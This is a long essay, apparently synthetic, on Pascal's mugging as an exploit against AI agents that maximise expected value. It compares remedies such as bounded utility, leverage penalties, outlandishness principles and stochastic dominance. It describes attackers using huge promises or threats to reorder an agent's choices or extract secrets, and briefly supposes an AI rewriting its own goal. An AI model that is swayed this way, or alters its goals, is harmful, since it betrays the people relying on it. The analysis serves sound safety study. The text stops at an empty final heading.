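# Pascal's Mugging as an Attack on AI Agents: Expected Value and Stochastic Dominance Compared

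## Expected value and the offer that exploits it

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks for a modest payment and promises, or threatens, something of enormous but finite size. The agent thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if it chooses by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products, a big enough promise makes paying the better option, and the stranger can make the promise as big as he likes. Philosophers use the case to test theories of rational choice. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat it as an attack, because a machine might follow this rule literally and hand over whatever the stranger wanted.

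One proposed remedy is a weaker rule based on stochastic dominance. An option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds the multiplying rule plausible in ordinary decisions, less plausible in Pascal's mugging and "intolerably paradoxical" in certain games of chance, and argues that dominance reasoning can keep most of what is good in it. The mugger exploits a feature of the multiplying rule that causes no trouble in everyday life, and whether dominance stops the mugger depends on what that feature is.

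### An ordinary choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) introduces the subject with a standard example. A cook has a small omelette in the pan and one more egg, which may be rotten. If she adds the egg and it is fresh, she gets a large omelette; if it is rotten, she ruins the whole omelette. If she leaves it out, she keeps the small omelette for certain.

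Suppose the large omelette is worth 10 to her, the small one 7 and the ruined one 0. These numbers are payoffs: the value to the agent of what an option turns out to yield, in the units of its own goal. Suppose also that she is 90 percent sure the egg is fresh. That is her credence, the probability she assigns to a claim. Cracking the egg now amounts to a prospect, meaning an option described only by its possible payoffs and their probabilities: 10 with probability 0.9, and 0 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

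0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Cracking the egg has a higher expected value than leaving it, which has an expected value of 7, so an agent who maximises expected value cracks it. If her credence were below 0.7, she would leave it alone.

An expected value does not show whether it comes from likely or unlikely outcomes. A certain 9 has the same expected value as a one-in-a-million chance of 9 million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more extreme example in which a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ has the same expected value as a certain 10²⁰, though most people are reluctant to treat the two as equivalent.

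### Two doctrines under one slogan

"Maximise the expectation" can mean two things, and the mugging threatens them to very different degrees.

One doctrine starts with a quantity that matters, such as lives saved or paperclips made, as specified by a moral theory or a designer. The agent ranks prospects by the expected amount of that quantity. Saving two thousand lives is twice as good as saving one thousand, and the same holds at every scale, so payoffs have no ceiling unless the world limits the quantity. The term "expected value" properly belongs to this doctrine.

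The other doctrine starts from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, the agent is in effect maximising the expected value of some utility function. The conditions are completeness (the agent can compare any two gambles), transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), continuity (for anything ranked between a better and a worse gamble, some mixture of the two is exactly as good) and independence (mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not change which side the agent prefers). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature. Decision theorists disagree about whether it measures something real, such as strength of desire, or only summarises the preferences.

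An agent of this second sort may care about lives and still have a utility function that climbs steeply over the first million and then flattens out. The four conditions don't require utility to be proportional to lives. If anything, they count against it, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the best-known sets of axioms all imply a bounded utility function, one with a finite upper limit. If utility had no limit, one could build a gamble with infinite expected utility by pairing ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities. Any chance of that gamble, however slight, would be better than every ordinary prize, so no mixture containing it could exactly match an ordinary prize, and continuity would fail. The argument assumes that the agent has preferences about gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

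The result depends on the choice of axioms. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave conditions for an expected-utility representation that do not require utility to have a limit. *Utility need not be bounded* attributes the limit to a defect in how the usual axioms handle infinite games. An agent that maximises the expectation of a fixed quantity without limit is therefore vulnerable to a mugger, but an agent that merely has consistent preferences is vulnerable only if its utility function also rises without limit, or at least very far.

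### Where the mugging comes from

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in October 2007. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in the threat, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below.

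Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, worried about a program that reasons by some practical version of Solomonoff induction. This formal method gives a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer its shortest description is. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, so a claim about that many people loses far less probability because of its size than it gains in stakes. A human being laughs at the stranger and plans for the likely case, but a program has no faculty beyond its code to recognize that the answer is absurd. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a philosopher tried the trick on such a program as a joke. He had no solution. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he could not state the principle behind his refusal.

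Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise and the post into a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, with Blaise Pascal as the victim. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a multiple of its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at about one in a thousand, so the mugger offers two thousand times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks he is much less likely to ever see 20,000 livres than 100.

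So the mugger changes his offer. He says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happy life. Before naming an amount, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has such powers and will keep any promise he makes, however large. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected surplus of nearly 100 days. Pascal has already agreed that his values have no upper limit and that he is not averse to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

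Pascal objected to the offer of 20,000 livres because his credence drops as the promise grows. The mugger gets him to commit in advance to a single credence for every possible promise, so Pascal can then no longer make that objection.

Both versions take their name from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should live as if God exists because eternal life is infinitely good, so any chance of it outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Critics of the wager have mostly objected to its use of infinity. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and Yudkowsky notes that it is easy to argue that the infinite expectations on each side cancel. With finite payoffs, if one scenario is even very slightly more probable than its opposite, a difference remains, and multiplying it by something like 3↑↑↑↑3 gives a figure that outweighs everything else in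 the calculation. In Bostrom's version, Pascal admits he has doubts about the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are finite.

The mugging also differs from the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. In the modern version somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays out 2ⁿ units, where n is the number of tosses. The expected value is

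½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no finite total. Every prize is finite, and three times out of four the player wins no more than 4, yet an agent maximising expected value would give up any finite sum to play, as Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, points out in a survey of such weaknesses. Doubting the bank does not help, since any non-zero credence that it will pay still leaves an infinite expectation. But the game needs infinitely many possible outcomes to produce its paradox, and a mugging needs two. Someone who thinks that expected value simply breaks down at infinity can dismiss both the wager and the game on that ground and will still owe the mugger five dollars.

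### The arithmetic of the offer

Call the attacker's demand c, the size of his promise a, and the agent's credence that he will keep it p. If the agent refuses, it gains and loses nothing. If it pays, it loses c for certain and gains a with probability p. The expected value of paying is therefore p × a − c, and paying is better than refusing whenever

p × a > c, or equivalently a > c / p.

The attacker does not have to persuade the agent of anything. He only has to name a number above c/p.

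Suppose the attacker demands 5 units and the agent gives his promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept. Then c/p is 5 trillion, and paying has a positive expected value for any promise above that. If he promises 10 trillion, the expected value is 10 − 5 = 5, so an agent that maximises expected value ought to pay. If the agent is a thousand times more sceptical, the attacker can add three zeros to the promise. If he wants 5 million instead of 5, he can add six. An agent that accepted a million separate offers on the original terms, with independent chances of success, would pay 5 million units for roughly a one-in-a-million chance of collecting on any of them, even though each payment had a positive expected value by its own estimate.

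Threats work the same way. Suppose the attacker says he will destroy something worth a unless the agent pays c. The expected value of refusing is −p × a and that of paying is −c, so the agent pays whenever p × a exceeds c. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, apply this to a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal. Someone who claims to control the universe threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a tiny amount of resources. They estimate that a credence of around 10⁻¹² would make it give in, and suggest that such a system might rewrite its own goal to stop being a target.

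In the threat version, p should be the probability of the harm if the agent refuses minus its probability if the agent pays. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people after receiving the money, in which case the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. The objection succeeds only if the two probabilities are equal, or so close that their difference multiplied by a is still less than c. The same correction applies to promises, since the stranger might conceivably deliver the reward without being paid.

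The attack depends on three conditions. First, the agent must be able to value outcomes highly enough. If nothing could be worth more than a billion units to it, then at a credence of one in a trillion no promise is worth more than a thousandth of a unit. Casper calls a goal such as producing as many paperclips as possible "insatiable", in contrast to goals whose value levels off towards a limit. Second, the agent's credence must not fall as fast as the promise grows. If doubling the promised amount a always halves the credence p, their product stays the same. Third, the agent must act on the expected value it calculates. Many people can follow the mugger's arithmetic, find no mistake in it and still keep their money, so they are not maximising expected value.

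### What an attacker could do with it

Vipul Razdan's preprint *Bounding the Long Tail* argues that agents are exposed to much more than the loss of five dollars. It treats long-shot offers as adversarial inputs, a term from computer security and machine learning for inputs designed to make a system fail. If an agent is unwilling to perform some action because it leads to a bad outcome, an attacker can promise a reward for performing it. In Razdan's notation, the expected utility of complying is p·U(R) + U(O), where R is the reward and O is the bad outcome. If O is worth −c, this is the same p × a − c as before.

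But the c in Razdan's formula need not be money. It can be the value the agent thinks would be lost by disclosing a secret or hurting someone. The attacker can also change how the agent ranks its options. If the agent prefers any outcome A to another outcome B, the attacker can attach a promise to B, and the agent will switch as soon as p × a exceeds the difference in value between them. By attaching promises of different sizes to different options, he can put the agent's choices in any order he likes. He loses nothing by making these promises because he never has to keep them.

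The attacker changes the agent's ranking of actions by changing its estimate of where they lead, but leaves its ranking of outcomes intact. The agent still prefers A to B, and would go back to choosing A if it came to believe that the promise was empty. Razdan therefore goes too far in concluding that the attacker has in effect rewritten the agent's utility function. The distinction may not help anyone the action harms, but it matters for the remedy, since an agent whose values are intact might recover once its beliefs or its decision rule improve.

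The preprint also describes the exploit as effective against every agent that does not round very small probabilities down to zero, but Razdan later acknowledges that a bounded utility function blocks it. The argument is entirely formal, and Razdan leaves simulated tests with deceptive actors to future work. It therefore establishes what a strict maximiser of unbounded value would do, but not whether any working system is one. Razdan also considers a case relevant to stochastic dominance, in which an agent first checks whether either option is at least as good as the other in every possible state of the world, and consults expected utility only if neither is. Refusing is better if the attacker is lying and paying is better if he is honest, so neither option passes the check, and the agent still pays because paying has the higher expected utility.

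### Exploitation or a long bet

An agent that pays the mugger will almost certainly lose its money, but so will most people who fund a research project with a slim chance of success, and people don't generally regard such projects as swindles. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against, or try to prevent, risks of about one in a million. According to *Pascal's mugging*, the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the subject, people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, when a mugging also requires a very small probability. Even so, many legitimate long shots have both high stakes and a very small probability of success.

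One difference between an honest long bet and a mugging is that the odds and prize of the honest bet are fixed before anyone approaches the agent. The number of people a vaccine would save, for example, doesn't depend on what its sponsor thinks of its chances. A mugger chooses the promised payoff a only to push p × a past c. If his victim were a thousand times more doubtful, he would promise a thousand times more, so scepticism doesn't protect the victim as it normally would against a liar.

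The other difference is that anyone can make the offer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that taking such threats seriously would let anyone "yank my chain" with a few unfounded assertions and some big numbers, and that once word got around there would be no acceptable outcomes left. An expected-value maximiser can partly account for this by including the cost of future muggings in c. If paying 5 today will attract a million more muggers, c is closer to 5 million. But however large c is, the attacker only needs to name stakes greater than c/p.

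Neither difference appears in the prospect. A mugging and an honest bet with the same c, a and p offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Expected value and stochastic dominance both depend only on those payoffs and probabilities, so both must treat the two offers alike.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek compares two offers that he stipulates have equal expected value. In Mugger, a shifty man offers to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for some pocket change. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and for the same pocket change she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he thinks many people would do the same. If expected value were all that counted, either both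 refusals would be permissible or neither would.

His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is merely improbable, whereas the magic is outlandish, meaning it could happen only if the world worked in a way the agent hardly believes it does. Ten heads in a row are unlikely but consistent with what anyone believes about coins, while a successful interdimensional rescue would force the agent to abandon its understanding of the world. Kaczmarek's principle lets an agent ignore outlandish outcomes when it decides, but the agent must still weigh merely improbable ones by their expected value.

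Kaczmarek first tries measuring how far each outcome departs from the agent's model of the world and averaging that distance over the models the agent takes seriously. This can give perverse results. He describes an agent with 49 percent credence in each of two models and 2 percent in a third. The outcome that each leading model favours is very distant on the other, so both outcomes fall just beyond the cut-off. The outcome that the 2 percent model favours is moderately distant on the leading two and falls just within it. The agent may then treat that outcome as certain. Kaczmarek therefore brings probability back into the principle, and counts an outcome as outlandish only if it occurs solely in models that together receive a tiny share of the agent's credence.

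Even in its final form, the principle permits an agent to refuse but does not forbid paying. Kaczmarek leans towards leaving it that way, though he admits it is awkward that an agent offered two equally unlikely outlandish bets, one with double the reward, could permissibly take the worse one. He also does not claim that the principle makes anyone immune to fraud, because the warlord could be lying as well. Under the principle, however, the mugger can no longer make up for implausibility by promising more. Once a growing promise exceeds what any person could deliver in the world as the agent understands it, the agent may disregard it.

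That probably explains why Bostrom's mugger seems so easy to dismiss, but it applies less well to a mugger with more believable premises. Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* has such a mugger, a man in a pub who wants a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a tiny but realistic probability that an everyday action could affect all of humanity, rather than on spells or other dimensions. He looks much like a swindler, but his argument has much the same form as the case for many honest long-shot bets.

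Some philosophers would say that the search for a difference is a mistake, because preferring the long shot is correct. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends this view by arguing that every way of avoiding it has worse consequences. If 10 trillion is large enough at a credence of one in a trillion, as expected value implies, the agent should hand over its 5 units. It will very probably regret paying, but that is true of most long shots, and a bet can be good without being likely to win. If paying seems absurd, the most likely explanation is that nobody's credence is really as high as one in a trillion, in which case the mistake is in p rather than in the rule. A fanatic need not pay a particular mugger, whose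 promise may be too small for the credence it earns, but must accept that for every credence above zero, there is some finite promise for which paying would be better.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the agent getting p right. No agent has a record of one-in-a-trillion forecasts to check itself against, and an error too small to notice in other decisions can determine the answer here. If the right credence is a thousand times smaller than the one the agent uses, the promise of 10 trillion has an expected value of 0.01 units instead of 10. Bostrom's mugger, however, argues for a higher credence. When Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in a quadrillion, the mugger remarks that Pascal must be very confident of his ability to tell a liar from an honest man. He has a point, because an agent that admits it could be wrong about almost anything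 will find it hard to defend a credence much lower than that.

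## Whether credence falls as fast as the promise grows

If the fault lies in p, an agent with good credences might never be in danger. Bigger promises are less believable, and if the agent's credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the attacker gains nothing by promising more. The agent can then keep maximising expected value.

The result depends on how fast p falls as a grows. Suppose p = k/a for some fixed number k. Then p × a equals k whatever the promise, so the expected value of paying is k − c, and an attacker who demands more than k gets nothing. If p falls faster than this, an enormous promise is worth less to the agent than a modest one. If p falls more slowly, p × a rises without limit and eventually exceeds any demand. The table compares three agents that all give a promise of 100 units a 2 percent chance of being kept.

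| Promise a | p × a if p = 200/a² | p × a if p = 2/a | p × a if p = 0.2/√a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 2 | 200 |

All three agents refuse to pay 5 units for a promise of 100. The third agent pays once the promise exceeds 625 units, although its credence has fallen to 0.8 percent by then.

Credence falls steeply for everyday sums, because few strangers could get 20,000 livres. But it has to go on falling as fast as the promise grows, however large the promise gets, and there is reason to expect it to stop. Beyond a certain size, only a stranger with extraordinary powers could fulfil the promise, and a being who can grant 10²⁰ happy days may well be able to grant 10⁴⁰.

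Solomonoff induction penalises the extra machinery that such a being requires. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013), a hypothesis that takes 332 bits to write down starts with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, enough to offset a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives (a googol). Yudkowsky thinks the 10¹⁸ happy days that Bostrom's mugger offers are too few to raise the problem, since he is willing to give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. Only offers on the scale of a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros, exceed the penalty. Offsetting a googolplex would take a description of about a googol bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

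*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, by the essayist Gwern, reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann found a credence independent of the promise "extremely implausible", and tries to supply the missing argument. It argues that such a credence is incoherent because there are infinitely many sums a mugger might pay, so if each had at least some fixed positive probability, the total would exceed 1. That is correct for the probability that he will pay exactly a. But the agent needs the probability that he will pay a given that he has promised a, and those probabilities don't have to add up to 1. An agent can coherently believe that a stranger keeps one promise in a thousand regardless of size, so a steep decline in credence needs some other justification.

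### Grounds for a steep decline

A stranger with real powers can honestly promise only what those powers allow, while a liar can name any number, so larger numbers should come disproportionately from liars. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* argued that once a number is too large to check or even imagine, it no longer matters what the number is.

This lowers p, but by a limited amount. Suppose one such stranger in a billion has unlimited powers and would pick the number 3↑↑↑3 one time in a million, while every liar picks it every time. The agent's credence is then about 10⁻¹⁵. Liars can't push it any lower, because they already name that number as often as they can. The product 10⁻¹⁵ × 3↑↑↑3 is still immense. Another commenter similarly argued that even a credence of one over the square root of the promised number, the rate in the last column of the table, leaves far too much at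 stake to ignore.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed tying the penalty to the number of people affected. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and reconstructs the reasoning. If at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event that decides the fate of N others, and at most ten such events can happen to each person, then an agent picked at random from everyone who exists has at most a 100/N chance of being in that position. This is the k/a rule with k equal to 100 lives. The rule has a real rationale, since if the number of people is finite, nearly everyone who comes to believe they are about to save 3↑↑↑3 others is deluded.

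The penalty counts people, so it fits some muggings better than others. Bostrom's mugger promises a very long life to one man, and a machine might care only about paperclips. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a network of causes rather than counting people, which might cover both cases. Gwern adds that in an infinite universe everybody could be able to affect N others, so the defence would depend on what cosmologists currently believe.

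Holden Karnofsky arrived at a steeper decline in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell recommends charities, and Karnofsky was warning donors about rough estimates of enormous benefits. His model treats an estimate as a noisy measurement. Before hearing it, the agent has a prior distribution (its credences in advance of the evidence) for the value of an action, here a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Somebody then puts the value of paying at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Bayes's rule averages the two figures, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

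(1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

The result is just under 1/X when X is large. A claimed value of 1 gives 0.5, 10 gives about 0.1, and a million gives about a millionth.

Two assumptions produce this. The first is that the error grows with the claim, so a true value near zero is only one standard deviation from the estimate and the agent can easily attribute the claim to error. The second is that the prior is normal. A normal curve has very thin tails, so it gives almost no probability to an action worth a million. If the prior were a symmetrical curve on which the chance of exceeding an amount a fell only as 1/a, the value of paying would settle near a constant as X grew, and with still fatter tails it would rise again. The philosopher Toby Ord objected along these lines in the comments. He accepted that one should adjust for a prior, but denied that the right prior in the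 mugger's case is normal or log-normal (normal on a logarithmic scale).

Karnofsky drew his prior from life experience. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sympathetic to his conclusion. But it questions whether experience of ordinary decisions can justify such confidence about sorcerers from another dimension. Anyone who reasoned that way would also be too sceptical of rare events that do happen. The essay instead builds the penalty into the prior before any evidence. An agent with such a prior could still vote on expected-value grounds, since one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of deciding a close election that affects N people.

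The obvious objection is that the agent is using motivated reasoning and declares a claim incredible because it dislikes the consequences of believing it. The essay's reply is that all learning rests on a similar assumption. Someone who starts by treating every sequence of 100 coin tosses as equally likely, and then sees 99 heads, must still put the chance of another head at one half. To learn anything, they have to favour simple patterns in advance, as Occam's razor recommends. A commenter answered that many other assumptions would also make learning possible, so usefulness is a weak reason to prefer one of them. The comparison is also awkward because Occam's razor, as Solomonoff induction formalises it, is what gave 3↑↑↑↑3 such a high starting probability.

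An agent that only corrects for its own mistakes gets less protection. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue, adding a friend who urges Pascal to allow for errors in his credences. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. He should then plan around the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever his impression of the mugger. If a mugger strikes him as one of the more honest kind, he should roughly halve his estimate of the offer's value. That is enough to reject an apparent 50 percent return, but not the hundredfold return that Bostrom's mugger offered. If a mugger strikes him as especially dishonest, he has probably underestimated the man and should be more willing to pay. In more realistic versions the discount can be much larger, but it is always finite, so a large enough offer can always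 outweigh it.

Gwern defends the proportional rule by arguing that an attacker can exploit any other rate. If credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, the attacker can make a larger promise, and if it falls faster, he can split the promise into many smaller ones. An agent that refuses to pay $20 for one huge promise may then pay a penny for each of 2,000 smaller promises, because each is disproportionately more believable. Gwern also argues that an agent whose constant is too generous will lower it each time a mugger fails to deliver, which limits its total losses.

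But dividing the promise also works against an agent whose credence is k/a, because it values every promise at k, however small. An agent with k = 2 refuses to pay 5 units for one promise but will pay 1 unit for each of five smaller ones. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a man declines to spend five dollars on a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people, then spends a penny on a promise one five-hundredth the size. The agent could avoid the trap by treating the whole series as a single promise. It could also let credence depend on the price, so that p = k × c/a, which seems to be what Gwern has in mind. But it is hard to see why a stranger who asks for half as much should be half as believable. Learning from broken promises doesn't help if the attacker promises rewards that the agent can never check.

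### Opposite outcomes

Even if an agent's credence doesn't fall fast enough as the promise grows, the enormous possibilities might still cancel each other out. One reader of *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably cause vast suffering in some world that simulates ours. Nobody refrains from typing it, because it might just as easily prevent the suffering.

As with threats, the decision depends on p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the chance that paying brings about the good outcome and p₂ is the chance that it brings about an equally bad one. With the keyboard, nothing favours either outcome, so it is reasonable to set p₁ equal to p₂. But the mugger has said which outcome he will bring about, and that favours one over the other. Yudkowsky argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that even if p₁ and p₂ started out exactly equal, hearing the word "save" would shift them by different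 amounts, and no mathematical requirement makes them balance again. For the expected gain and loss from a promise of a googolplex lives to roughly cancel, p₁ and p₂ would have to agree to about a googol decimal places.

The agent is no safer if p₂ is larger. It will then refuse however large the promised reward is, and someone who knows this can stop it from taking an action by promising to reward that action.

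### A penalty that resists evidence

The main objection to a steep prior is that it may stop an agent from believing the mugger even when the evidence is strong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his listener puts the chance that the offer is real at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows himself at a console with a button that will save those lives. The listener still refuses. He would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome the odds, and his eyes supply perhaps a million bits a second. The chance that his neurons have misfired and invented the whole scene will always exceed one in a googolplex.

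A few days later a colleague shows him some simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. If that were true, people alive today would have enormous leverage, because they could prevent that future by destroying themselves. The penalty therefore requires him to reject the equations. This is worse than mishandling a magician, because he now has to reject a physical theory that fits all the data.

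The difficulty goes away at smaller scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived are responsible for all of it. The leverage penalty gives this a starting probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. Gwern complains that under Hanson's rule, humanity should initially give itself perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to do anything about global warming, because so many future people would benefit. That starting probability is odd, but 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it.

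Ordinary updating also changes what the listener should do after seeing the portal. Suppose that morning he would have put the chance of seeing such a thing at less than one in a billion, and that it is just what he would expect to see if the mugger were honest. His credence rises from 1/N to about a billion over N, so paying now saves a billion lives in expectation. He should pay, but he would be no more willing to if the mugger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3. Under the leverage penalty, an attacker gains nothing by naming a larger number and has to produce evidence. This is a considerable improvement, although the agent has to allow for the possibility of fakery when it judges how strong the evidence is.

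Yudkowsky is uneasy about an agent that hands over the money while insisting that the chance of doing any good is practically zero. He says that if the sky opened, he would conclude that his original credence had been a mistake and start again. He admits that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards but defends it as sensible for a reasoner who can't work out everything his beliefs imply. It also helps him answer the objection from Bostrom's mugger that nobody can be so sure of spotting a liar. He grants that he could not make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only once. But if he raised his credence in every outlandish claim for that reason, his credences in rival claims would add up to more than 1.

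A leverage penalty is not enough to keep the expected value finite. If the chance of saving N people is 1/N, each possible N contributes one expected life, and there are infinitely many values of N. Yudkowsky combined it with the usual complexity penalty so that the sum can converge. He offered this as his best idea for a prior that one might build into an AI, and called the problem "wide-open".

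### When there is no expected value to maximise

An expected utility sum that fails to converge is a threat even without a mugger, since the agent can think of outlandish hypotheses on its own. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a theorem about this for agents like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings.

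In de Blanc's set-up, the agent acts, the environment returns a perception, and the cycle repeats forever. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the actions so far. The agent assigns a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could implement. These probabilities must have a computable lower bound, such as one proportional to 2⁻ⁱ for the i-th program on a list. Utility depends on the infinite sequence of perceptions and has no upper limit. A program must be able to take any number and find a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

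The proof then needs a quantity that grows faster than the probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs on a list produces when run on the input 0, ignoring programs that never stop. No computable function stays above B, even with a constant added. If f(n) + c were greater than B(n) for every n, with f computable and c constant, one could write a program that finds its own position k on the list and outputs f(k) + c. B(k) would then be at least f(k) + c, which is a contradiction.

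Each record-setting program can be converted into an environment that supplies a string of perceptions worth at least the program's output, B(n), whatever the agent does. The environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, so that evidence never lowers its probability. Because the conversion and the probability floor are both computable, one over the environment's probability is at most some computable function of n. B(n) exceeds that function for infinitely many n, and for those n the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1.

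A series with infinitely many terms of 1 or more has no finite sum. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, the same argument applies to losses, and the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The environments in the proof do not depend on the agent's actions, so they add the same terms to every policy, and these terms cancel when policies are compared by their differences. But one could construct other environments that reward one action and not another, and then the differences would not converge either.

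De Blanc's theorem assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, which he calls perhaps the "most philosophically questionable" of his assumptions. He compares it to supposing that a person cares about perceiving their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. The theorem does not cover an agent that wants lives saved or paperclips made whether or not it sees them, though he thinks the argument might extend to some such goals. LessWrong's entry on the mugging warns against reading the result as a proof that unbounded utility is always inconsistent.

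De Blanc lists other ways to avoid divergence, including using a smaller set of hypotheses or a bounded utility function, the second of which guarantees convergence. A prior that penalised hypotheses for the computing time they need could also remove the computable floor. Yudkowsky had raised that idea in *Pascal’s Mugging* but distrusted it because it would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

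*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extended AIXI to any continuous utility function and proved that an optimal policy exists. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous function of its infinite history must be bounded. This excludes unbounded goals, such as keeping a light off for as long as possible before it first comes on, with no credit if it never does.

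It would be convenient if only such idealised learners had this trouble. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that real evidence may create it for anyone who counts all lives equally, whenever they occur, and adds up their value. A simple illustration is the Pasadena game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads on toss n. The player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. The expected value is

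1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

and by adding the terms in a different order one can reach any total. If there is any chance that someone will one day play this game for moral stakes, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Wilkinson concedes that one might reasonably give that no chance at all.

The more serious case is a model of life spreading through space. As the universe expands, clusters of civilisation drift out of one another's reach, so no local disaster can end them all. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The clusters' combined lifespan can then vary very widely, and life in them might be good or bad on average. Wilkinson approximates the result with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the chance that the future is worth more than some value a falls only as 1/√a for large a, and the chance that it is worth less than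 −a falls at the same rate. The good outcomes contribute positive infinity to the expected value and the bad outcomes contribute negative infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

Any credence above zero in the model is enough to stop expected value theory from ranking any option above another. It can't even rank Sugar Puffs and Frosties as equally good breakfasts when the choice makes no difference to the future. One could again reply by assigning the model a credence of exactly zero, but it is much harder to be certain that life will never spread in this way than that nobody will ever play a particular game with a coin.

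As a repair, Wilkinson proposes ordering an option's outcomes from worst to best, cutting the same small share of probability from each end, and taking the expected value of what remains. If that value approaches a limit as the cuts shrink towards zero, the limit is the option's value. The method correctly values the symmetrical Aquila game at 0, and an extended version compares the harder cases. It violates the independence condition, so mixing the same third gamble into two options can change which ranks higher. It also implies, in a result Wilkinson calls surprising, that if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in the chance that it happens outweighs any finite benefit today. An attacker could exploit such an agent more easily than the mugger exploits Pascal, because he could ask for any finite sum once he had convinced the agent that his plans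 made a good far future very slightly more likely, without having to name a large number.

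## What stochastic dominance says about a mugging

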